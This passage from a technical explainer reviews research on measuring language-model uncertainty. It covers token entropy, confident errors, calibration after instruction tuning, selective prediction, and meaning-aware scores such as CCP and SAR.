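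Across the full range of entropies, the small and large models' values were strongly correlated, so a tool that marks the highest entropies first will tend to favour positions where a better model would also be uncertain. In the paper's Wikipedia examples, the positions where only the small model was uncertain were typically dates, people's names and technical terms, which a reader would want to check.

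The AUROCs above 0.9 overstate how well a probe would work in practice, because the researchers discarded the intermediate cases. When they kept all the positions and split them at a large-model entropy of 1 bit, the linear probe for the 7- and 65-billion-parameter pair scored 0.83, compared with 0.58 for entropy. On text with the natural mix of positions, the method has high precision but low recall, so it misses many of the positions it should mark.

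Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model or training, which tests whether the small model copies a suggested next word. Suppose the text is "Vänern is the largest lake in" and one candidate is "Norway". The researchers place the sentence completed with "Norway" before the original text, separate the two with a marker for the start of a new document, and calculate the next-token distribution again. They repeat this for several candidates and use the lowest resulting entropy as the score. A model that lacks the fact should be more likely to copy the suggestion, which lowers the entropy. When many continuations are reasonable, as after "Vänern is", one earlier example shouldn't rule out the others, so the entropy should stay higher.

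They first showed that a small model can learn this behaviour from artificial questions, some with fixed answers and others with a new random answer each time. The trained model copied suggested answers only for those with fixed answers. On Wikipedia, the method reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 0.61 for the 30-billion-parameter one, against 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy. It failed on Pythia, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54. Copying also doesn't reliably show prior doubt, since the irrelevant bank balance changed GPT-4o's answer for Mount Bartle Frere although the model had been almost certain of the right height.

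The main weakness of the study is that the larger model may not know the fact either. If both models are unsure which country Vänern is in, the position is labeled aleatoric, although the fact can be found in any atlas. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their aleatoric group is a catch-all for this reason. The labels also don't depend on whether the larger model is right. If it were certain of "Norway", the position would count as epistemic, even though Vänern is in Sweden.

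A test with known answers would avoid this problem. The researchers tried to build one from Wikidata, a database of facts, by asking either for the author of a book, which has one right answer, or for a book by an author, which has at least five. They could not produce enough varied prompts, and the models did not respond to the prompts as expected. The published results show that probes can predict a larger model's confidence, but this is only indirect evidence that probes can detect missing facts.

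Bakman and colleagues later used a different stand-in, the same model with the best possible prompt. They proved that the epistemic part of the uncertainty is at most a constant times the distance between the model's hidden states with and without that prompt. Because nobody can find the best possible prompt, they estimated the distance from three features of the hidden state, which are meant to capture whether the model relies on a supplied passage, understands it and answers honestly. A single prompt cannot supply every fact the model lacks, but this matters less when the passage contains the answer.

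The method was tested on questions about such passages and evaluated with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is higher when wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. It beat other methods trained on the same labelled examples by up to 13 points. The test only measured how well the scores rank whole answers, so it doesn't show that the method can find the words the model is unsure about.

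### Answers that should be random

If a user asks a model to roll a die, we would want high entropy. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts of this kind, such as requests to flip a coin, draw a card or pick a Shakespeare play. A second version of each prompt explicitly asked for a fair or random choice. Each model answered every version five times and had to reply with only the result.

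The table gives the mean entropies in bits for five of the ten prompts.

| Task | Fair choice | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, explicit prompt | DeepSeek, plain prompt | DeepSeek, explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1.58 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Die | 2.58 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Shakespeare play | 5.29 | 0.89 | 2.98 | 0.14 | 1.10 |
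| Playing card | 5.70 | 2.44 | 3.49 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

All the answers were valid, but entropy was always lower than it would be for a fair choice. Both models answered "heads" to all ten coin prompts and "4" to all ten die prompts. Explicitly asking for randomness often raised the entropy, but sometimes lowered it.

These results count against the premise that low entropy means the model is sure of the word. GPT-4.1 gave "4" an average probability of 0.96 on the plain prompt, but there was no actual roll to be sure about. In follow-up conversations, both models described the correct probabilities. The low entropy therefore reflects a strong preference for one of six equally acceptable answers and is not evidence for that answer.

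One could object that a language model learns to predict text, and that people who write down an imaginary coin flip may not choose heads half the time. Toney-Wails and Wails attribute the outputs to patterns in the training data. The right entropy also depends on what the user asks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a model that has to predict the probability of heads. The ideal answer is "50%", so the entropy should be near zero even though the coin flip is random.

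Toney-Wails and Wails had probabilities for only the top 20 tokens and combined all the others into one entry. With 21 entries, the entropy at a single position can be at most 4.39 bits, which is less than the fair value for seven of the ten prompts. Some answers, such as "Queen of Hearts", also span several tokens, and the interface gives no probabilities for sequences the model did not write. The coin, die and rock-paper-scissors prompts avoid both problems, so they are the best evidence.

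DeepSeek's results for the die are still hard to explain. It answered "4" all ten times, but the average probability of that answer was 0.3 with the plain prompt and 0.59 with the explicit one. If the model had sampled from those probabilities, the chance of ten "4"s would be well below one in a thousand. The service may have sampled from a sharper distribution than the one it reported. GPT-4.1's figures for the die do not have this problem.

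### Which part of a request is unclear

When a request is ambiguous, the places where entropy is high might show what is missing. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, tested this on a model that turns plain-English requests into commands for a Juniper network switch. For example, a request to create a user account with operator privileges becomes "set system login user" followed by the user's name and "class operator". Words such as "login" and "class" are keywords in Juniper's fixed syntax. The user's name is a parameter, which the person making the request has to supply.

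The researchers expected a missing value to raise the entropy of parameters, and an unclear task description to raise the entropy of keywords. For each request, they sampled up to 30 commands and scored each word by the highest entropy among its tokens. They then averaged the scores across the commands, separately for keywords and parameters.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on 941 examples and tested it on 198 requests, 59 from an existing data set and 139 new. Each request had one score from 0 to 2 for missing parameters and another from 0 to 3 for an unclear description. To isolate each source of ambiguity, they used only requests that scored zero on the other.

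They also varied how much help the model received. The table shows how closely the ranking of requests by entropy matched their ranking by ambiguity (Spearman correlation), and the share of commands that exactly matched the reference. All figures are for 30 samples.

| Help for the model | Parameter entropy and missing values | Keyword entropy and unclear description | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
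| None | 0.43 | 0.53 | 20% |
| First two keywords of the command | 0.47 | 0.36 | 23% |
| The missing values | 0.44 | 0.53 | 21% |
| General form of the command | 0.85 | 0.44 | 67% |

Every correlation is positive, the 0.85 is especially strong, and using only five samples changed the correlations little. If the model knows the form of the command, high parameter entropy is a good sign that the user left out a value. An operator could then ask the user for that value instead of a rephrasing of the whole request.

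The other rows are less convincing. If parameter entropy rises because a value is missing, supplying the value should remove most of the effect, but the correlation was 0.44 when the missing values were supplied and 0.43 without any help. Likewise, giving the model the general form of the command gives it all the keywords, yet keyword entropy still had a correlation of 0.44 with how unclear the description was. The entropies may have been much lower in those cases, but a rank correlation wouldn't show this because it doesn't depend on their size. The ambiguous requests may also have been harder for other reasons.

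The study also doesn't report how strongly missing values correlate with keyword entropy, or unclear descriptions with parameter entropy. If those correlations were as high as the ones it does report, entropy would show that a request is ambiguous but not which part of it is. The scores are also averages over all keywords or all parameters, so the results don't show whether entropy can pick out one missing value from several.

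### Assigning uncertainty to the words of the prompt

Token entropy is measured on the output, so it doesn't show which words in the request caused the uncertainty. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) assigns the uncertainty to parts of the prompt. Its method, ShaQ, uses language models to find ambiguous phrases, write possible clarifications of each, answer the prompt under every combination of clarifications, and group the answers by meaning. It then calculates how much each clarification reduces the entropy of the answers.

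In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial institution or a riverbank. If each reading has a probability of 0.5 and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution, then "yes" has a probability of 0.25 and the entropy of the answer is 0.81 bits.

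Clarifying one phrase removes 0.31 bits on average if the other is still ambiguous, but 0.50 bits if the other is already clear. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages these reductions over the two possible orders of clarification. This assigns about 0.41 bits to each phrase, and the two shares add up to the full 0.81. If we instead measured each phrase's effect only when it was clarified last, the total would be 1 bit, which is more than the entropy.

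Any entropy that remains after clarification may come from missing knowledge, but ShaQ doesn't locate it. ShaQ detected ambiguous prompts better than semantic entropy did. With GPT-4 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions, ShaQ's AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for semantic entropy. With GPT-5.4 mini on AmbiEnt, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 0.78 and 0.58. ShaQ doesn't need token probabilities, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of ambiguous phrases.

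Lee and colleagues also had a language model play the user and revise ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. When the model was given ShaQ's scores for each phrase, it changed 5.5 words on average and entropy fell by 0.039, compared with 6.5 words and 0.033 when it was given a single semantic entropy score for the whole question. The difference of one word is modest, and a revised question with lower entropy may still not be the one a real user meant to ask.

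## Confident errors

A reader who checks only the underlined words assumes that the model is sure of the other words and that they are therefore right. Low entropy supports only the first assumption. Whether a word is right depends on what the model learned and what the prompt contains.

GPT-3.5 divided its probability between two heights for Mount Bartle Frere, apparently because its training data contained both. If every website had copied the outdated 1,622 metres, a model trained on them would give "622" almost all the probability, so both token entropy and semantic entropy would be close to zero.

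*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake self-consistent if a model repeats it in every sample. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more so, and therefore made up a larger share of the total. All four types of detection method tested detected them poorly. Because different models often repeat different mistakes, the researchers also gave a probe the hidden states of a second model, which improved detection in three model families.

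### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it has learned correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, searched for such errors in four steps:

1. They asked a question in a plain format, with three solved examples, and collected one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. If the model consistently gave the reference answer, they counted the fact as known.
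2. They put a new introduction and one solved example before the same question, and had the model answer by greedy decoding.
3. They kept the answers that no longer matched the reference, and removed synonyms and other near misses.
4. They measured how certain the model was of each remaining answer.

In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, contains spelling mistakes, and explains that Bob only has to pass the test. This second introduction is a less convincing way to check for confident errors, because a wrong answer from Bob would be a reasonable continuation of the text. The child's request gives the model no such reason to answer wrongly, yet with it Mistral-7B got 691 TriviaQA questions wrong and 18,916 right among those it knew the answers to, an error rate of 3.5%. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches,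 the rate was 10.7%.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples. Here are their examples of confident errors, all from Natural Questions with the child's introduction.

| Model | Question | Reference | Model's answer | First-token probability | Semantic entropy |
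|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Measure of the number of species in an area | biodiversity | species richness | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Llama | Writer of the song "It's the climb" | Alexander | Miley Cyrus | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | Random genetic change in a small population | genetic drift | mutation | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-Instruct | Actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space* | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 | 0.23 |
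| Llama-Instruct | Gas given off by concentrated hydrochloric acid | hydrogen chloride | hydrogen gas | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Publisher of the third Harry Potter book | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 | 0.00 |

A tool that underlines positions with entropy above 1 bit would mark the errors of the first three models, which are base models. Under greedy decoding, the entropy at a position is at least the surprisal of the written token, which is 1.69, 1.25 and 1.03 bits in these cases. The tool would not mark the last two errors, because the written tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, which keeps the entropy below half a bit however the remaining probability is spread.

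Two of the six labels are doubtful. Species richness is the usual term for the number of species in an area, and Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake of *Lost in Space*. Because a model is often certain of a right answer, wrongly marking right answers as errors can inflate the number of confident errors.

### Where certainty begins

To count errors made with certainty, Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that misplaced the fewest answers, where a misplaced answer is a wrong one above the threshold or a right one below it. Suppose five wrong answers have certainties of 0.20, 0.30, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90, and five right answers have 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.67 misplaces two answers, the wrong one at 0.90 and the right one at 0.50. Every threshold outside the range from 0.65 to 0.70 misplaces more, so the threshold falls in that range and only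 one of the five errors, the one at 0.90, counts as certain.

Right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones in the real data. If the example had ten right answers at each of the five values, a threshold of 0.67 would misplace eleven answers and one of 0.40 would misplace three. The best threshold would be lower, so three of the five errors would count as certain. The researchers avoided this by drawing equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which sets a stricter threshold and counts fewer errors as certain.

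Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold. This count doesn't show that confident errors are a distinct group, because some errors will nearly always be above the threshold when the certainties of right and wrong answers overlap. The researchers therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under both introductions. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. The overlap for the least certain errors was 14%. For the base version of Mistral, the overlap was 28% for the most certain errors and 23% for the least certain, so the evidence for a distinct group comes mainly from the instruction-tuned models.

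### How the share varies

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search with 56 prompts phrased more naturally, including requests for help and instructions to answer accurately. Human raters judged these prompts neutral, but the careful wording did not prevent errors. In a related test, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

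The researchers also tested whether the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. They shifted its hidden states in a direction associated with right answers, a technique called steering. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions that the model had earlier answered correctly six times out of six, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly. Since steering supplies no new facts, the difference suggests that the grouping at least partly separates errors the model made despite having the knowledge from errors it made because it lacked it.

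Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were made with certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The table shows results for three of the models, averaged over seven groups of prompts.

| Model | Questions | By token probability | By gap between top two tokens | By semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 42.1% | 20.0% |
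| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 22.4% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Natural Questions | 28.7% | 27.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 24.8% | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Natural Questions | 28.7% | 29.0% | 24.0% |

For the base Mistral, the share roughly doubles from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, and it is much lower when measured by semantic entropy than by token probability. The choice of measure matters less for the instruction-tuned models. The standard deviation across groups of prompts is 2 to 10 points in these rows.

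On Natural Questions, about 20% of the base Mistral's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A fixed entropy threshold would therefore tend to miss more of the instruction-tuned model's errors. The instruction-tuned model has a smaller share of errors classed as certain by token probability, but each model has its own threshold for certainty, so the shares don't show which model's errors are more certain.

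These percentages are shares of the errors, which were fairly few. The base Mistral got about 5% of known TriviaQA questions wrong with natural prompts, and 17.6% of those errors were certain by token probability, so roughly 0.9% of known questions led to a confident error. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives 3.6%. Wrong labels probably explain only a small part of this. The researchers checked forty supposed errors by hand and found one that was essentially correct, although with so small a sample the true rate could be several times higher.

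The range also leaves out every question that the model never answered correctly, which was over 60% of Natural Questions. That group includes questions the model answers with widely repeated falsehoods. So the share of *all* errors with low entropy could fall outside 9% to 43%.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 should be correct. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with a confidence of 0.9 on half of them and 0.6 on the rest.

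| Confidence | Answers | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model | Gap, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row. It is zero for the first model and 0.15 for the second. The calibrated model still gets five of its 50 high-confidence answers wrong. A reader can use its confidence to estimate how often such errors happen, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

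Using confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones gives an AUROC of 0.70 for the calibrated model and 0.71 for the overconfident one. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a detector can have a fairly good score even if the probabilities it uses are far too high.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The entropy over the answer options would be low for both models, about 0.3 bits, but GPT-3.5 would be wrong more than six times as often. So an entropy threshold that works for one model may be useless for another.

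OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report is an early source on how later training affects calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) harm calibration even when accuracy improves. RLHF trains a model on people's preferences between responses.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect on six newer models, using MMLU's multiple-choice questions and treating the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. It also tested whether the damage came from the training itself or from the chat template, the format that separates the user's messages from the model's.

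| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

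Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Most of the increase in ECE came from the training, and the template added about 0.03 on average. Gemma 3 4B, the extreme case, was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42, which is about what we would expect if it gave every chosen answer a probability of 1. Its entropy would then be almost no help in identifying wrong answers. The larger model in each family was better calibrated after tuning than the smaller one, but it was also more accurate, which limits how overconfident it could be.

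Researchers have proposed several causes of confident errors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work showing that the reward models used in training often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct, and other work suggesting that optimising for human preferences takes probability away from alternative answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy.

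### When whole answers are calibrated

In multiple-choice tests, the whole answer is one token. For free-form answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence in that answer. If the largest group has 35 of the 50 responses, the confidence is 0.7, and a calibrated model should be right on 70% of such questions.

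In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or a sentence. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were not calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

The proposed explanation starts with pretraining, which teaches a base model to reduce its surprisal at real text. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 although that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average surprisal at the true answer is 1.00 bits. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce that to 0.97 bits, so training should push the model towards the calibrated value.

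This correction is possible only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would improve it. Their proofs for the other steps cover only weaker versions of the claim, so the full explanation is still a conjecture.

The explanation predicts two exceptions, and the experiments support both. The first is training that rewards preferred responses instead of reducing surprisal. A version of Mistral-7B trained only to imitate example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences made its calibration significantly worse. The second is step-by-step reasoning, where the model cannot easily predict its answer in advance. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were *under*confident. Their most common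 answer was almost always right, even when it accounted for a much smaller share of the samples, so high semantic entropy would wrongly suggest an error.

Calibration is averaged over a set of questions, so a well-calibrated model can still give a false height for Mount Bartle Frere with high confidence. A model may give 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.98, and get two wrong because its sources were wrong. It would be perfectly calibrated on those answers, but its confidence would be the same for the two wrong answers as for the 98 correct ones.

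Rewording the question may reveal some confident errors that repeated sampling doesn't. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base model was already well calibrated on single phrasings of a question, and using several phrasings improved its calibration little. The study suggests that later training may tie a model too closely to particular wordings. This would fit Simhi and colleagues' finding that models changed a correct answer when the question had a new introduction.

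### Refusing to answer when the entropy is high

Some systems use entropy to decide whether to answer, a method called selective prediction. A developer sets a target, such as at most 10% wrong answers, and finds the entropy threshold that meets it on a set of test questions. The system declines to answer when entropy is above the threshold.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four instruction-tuned or comparable models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions). Many of Qwen3-4B's TriviaQA answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and some of those were wrong.

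Suppose 60 answers have an entropy of zero and nine of them are wrong. No entropy threshold can separate the nine from the rest, so a system that answers any of these questions has an expected error rate of 15%. The system can meet a 10% target only by refusing every question. The researchers found a similar lower limit for Ministral-8B on BioASQ, where the actual error rate stayed well above strict targets.

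Part of this problem comes from the small number of samples. Phillips and colleagues used discrete semantic entropy with ten samples. If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.9, all ten samples give that answer about 35% of the time, and the measured entropy is zero although the true value is at least 0.47 bits. More samples would reveal the uncertainty in some of these cases, but not in those where the model assigns nearly all its probability to the wrong answer.

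The researchers added a second signal, a probe that predicts from the hidden state at the end of the prompt whether the answer will be correct. Unlike a semantic entropy probe, this probe needs training questions with labelled answers. They then trained a simple classifier to combine the two scores. The table shows the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
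|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The combination helps Qwen and Gemma but makes detection worse for Llama and Ministral. Across the three question sets, it beats semantic entropy in only five of twelve cases, and its average AUROC is lower on both medical sets. These results conflict with the paper's claim that the combination consistently improves on the entropy baselines.

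The combination also had mixed results in meeting a target error rate. Compared with semantic entropy, it reduced the average gap between the actual and target rates from 8.4 to 5.3 percentage points on TriviaQA but increased it from 10.9 to 15.6 on BioASQ. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Adding the probe gives a clearer gain over the average surprisal of the answer's tokens, which takes only one response to calculate. Mean AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but the probe alone reached 0.80, so the average surprisal contributed very little.

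The same figures are also the best evidence in favour of entropy. Semantic entropy alone had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88 on TriviaQA, so wrong answers usually had higher entropy than right ones. Simhi and colleagues found the same pattern even among questions that the models could answer. On average, low entropy is evidence that an answer is right, but AUROC can be high even when there is a substantial group of errors that entropy cannot detect.

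Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Eighty of the wrong answers have higher entropy than every right answer, and the other 20 have the same distribution of entropies as the right ones. The AUROC for detecting errors by entropy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Removing the 80 high-entropy errors lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.2%, but entropy can't distinguish the 20 remaining errors from the right answers.

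## Scores that adjust token probabilities for meaning

When a model makes a confident error, its predictions contain hardly any variation to reinterpret. High uncertainty scores on correct words are easier to deal with, because a method can try to recognise harmless choices, such as what to mention next, and discount them. Semantic entropy does this for whole answers. The methods in this section keep a score for each word or short phrase, so a reader can still see which parts of an answer are uncertain.

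### Counting only the alternatives that conflict

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three things a model may be uncertain about when it writes a biography. It may be unsure what kind of fact to give next, such as the year or the place of birth. It may be choosing between wordings, such as "art" and "painting". Or it may be unsure about the fact itself, such as which year it was. Only the last kind affects whether the text is true, and their measure, Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), tries to isolate it:

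1. Take the ten most probable words at the position, completing any that span several tokens.
2. Put each alternative in place of the written word, and have an entailment model compare the two versions of the claim.
3. If the new version entails the original, count the alternative as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, count it as a rival answer. If it does neither, treat it as a different kind of fact and leave it out.
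4. Divide the probability of the words with the same meaning by the probability of those words and the rivals together.

With $E$ for the words that entail the original (including the written word itself) and $C$ for those that contradict it, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{CCP} = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} p_k}{\sum_{k \in E} p_k + \sum_{k \in C} p_k}$$

Suppose a model writes "She was born in 1941". The table gives two invented distributions for the last word.

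| Candidate | Relation to "1941" | Probability, model A | Probability, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Written word | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1942 | Contradicts | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Norway | Neither | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bergen | Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both distributions contain the same four probabilities, so both have a token entropy of 1.85 bits. But model A's uncertainty is mostly about whether to give a year or a place, while much of model B's is about which year to give. CCP is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 for model A and 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 for model B.

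Fadeeva and colleagues score a whole claim by multiplying the CCPs of its words and subtracting the product from 1. They set the CCP of function words such as "was" and "in" to 1. If "born" has a CCP of 0.95, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.24 for model A and 0.46 for model B. The tool highlights claims whose uncertainty is above a threshold, but leaves a word unmarked if it also belongs to a claim below the threshold.

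The top of the fraction includes the written word's probability and the bottom is at most 1, so CCP is never lower than that probability. Switching from plain probability to CCP at a fixed threshold can therefore only remove marks. CCP can still help a developer find more errors, because with fewer false alarms the developer can set a stricter threshold. Fadeeva and colleagues saw this in some of their examples.

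The test used biographies of 100 famous people. FactScore, an automatic tool that checks claims against Wikipedia, labeled the claims in the English texts. The entropy baseline in the table is the highest token entropy in each claim, which worked better than the average in preliminary tests.

| Model | Claims without support | AUROC of token entropy | AUROC of CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
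| Vicuna 13B | 22% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Jais 13B | 16% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11% | 0.53 | 0.58 |

CCP also outperformed token entropy in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, where people checked the claims. CCP scored between 0.56 and 0.68, and entropy between 0.48 and 0.61. The improvement is consistent, but entropy's scores were low to begin with. Even with CCP, the average precision for Vicuna (roughly the share of marked claims that are wrong, averaged over thresholds) was 0.24, compared with about 0.22 for marking claims at random.

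Some of the weakness may come from the labels. FactScore agreed with human annotators on only 77% of the 100 Vicuna claims that they also checked. CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 against the human labels, compared with 0.69 for token entropy and 0.72 for FactScore itself, which can look things up. This is encouraging, although 100 claims is a small sample.

Individual scores can still be badly wrong. The correct claim that the physicist Werner Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute had an uncertainty of 1.0. That is higher than the 0.82 for the false claim that the campaigner Marie Stopes died on October 20, 1958, when she actually died on October 2.

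CCP depends heavily on the entailment model. Suppose a model has written "She won the" and splits its probability among the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. One person could win more than one of them, so a strict entailment model would find no contradiction. CCP would then be 1, the score for complete certainty, despite the split. CCP can detect the uncertainty here only if the entailment model treats compatible facts as contradictory. Fadeeva and colleagues' example relies on the same treatment, because they count "painting", "acting" and "sculpture" as contradictory fields of study.

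CCP's performance also depends on how much text the entailment model is given. On Vicuna's biographies, CCP had an AUROC of 0.66 when the context was only the earlier words of the same claim. When the context was everything earlier in the sentence, the entailment model accepted too many alternatives as equivalent, and the AUROC fell to 0.59, slightly below that of plain token entropy.

The entailment model added only 8% to the running time, and a smaller version that worked equally well added 3%. These figures exclude the time GPT-4 took to split the text into claims. CCP also needs several alternative tokens at each position. Cutting the number from ten to five lowered the AUROC by 0.02, and five was the most that OpenAI's interface then returned.

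### Weighting words by what they contribute

CCP already treats function words as certain, whatever their probabilities. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, replace this yes-or-no rule with a weight for every token. Their method, SAR, deletes one token at a time and measures how much the meaning of the text changes. A model trained to compare sentences rates the similarity of the question and answer before and after the deletion, from 0 to 1. The token's relevance $R_i$ is 1 minus this similarity. SAR then divides each relevance by the total for the answer and multiplies it by the token's surprisal:

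$$\text{score}_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_n R_n} \times \big(-\log_2 p_i\big)$$

In an example from Duan and colleagues, a model is asked what the ratio of an object's mass to its volume is called, and it answers "density of an object". The following calculation uses invented numbers.

| Token | Surprisal (bits) | Similarity after deletion | Weight | Weighted surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
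| of | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| an | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| object | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The token "of" has three-quarters of the total surprisal, perhaps because the model could have stopped after "density". Weighting reduces the share for "of" to under a third and makes "density" the highest-scoring token.

Weighting tokens by meaning made almost no difference in the paper's own tests, although the idea is sensible. Duan and colleagues had four chat models with 13 to 33 billion parameters answer trivia and science questions, and sampled five responses to each question. The plain sum of surprisals had an average AUROC of 0.675 for detecting wrong answers, and the weighted version had 0.678. A separate part of SAR, which compares whole responses with one another, reached 0.727 by itself and 0.724 with the token weights added. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from comparing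 responses, which cannot show which word is in doubt.

Duan and colleagues motivate the weights with the finding that irrelevant tokens account for much more of the total uncertainty than relevant ones. They summed uncertainty over all tokens at each level of relevance. Most tokens have low relevance, so their total would be large even if each were no more uncertain than a relevant token. The finding explains why an unweighted sum is noisy, but not whether an underlined function word is more likely than an underlined noun to be a false alarm.

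SAR also has trouble with repetition. If we delete the first city from "He studied at Oxford and still lives in Oxford", the remaining text, "He studied at and still lives in Oxford", means almost the same. The first "Oxford" would get a low weight, even though that is where the model chose between Oxford and Cambridge. Because the weights in an answer add up to 1, a word's score also tends to shrink as the answer gets longer, so a fixed threshold would mark fewer words in long answers.

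### Passing doubt on to later words

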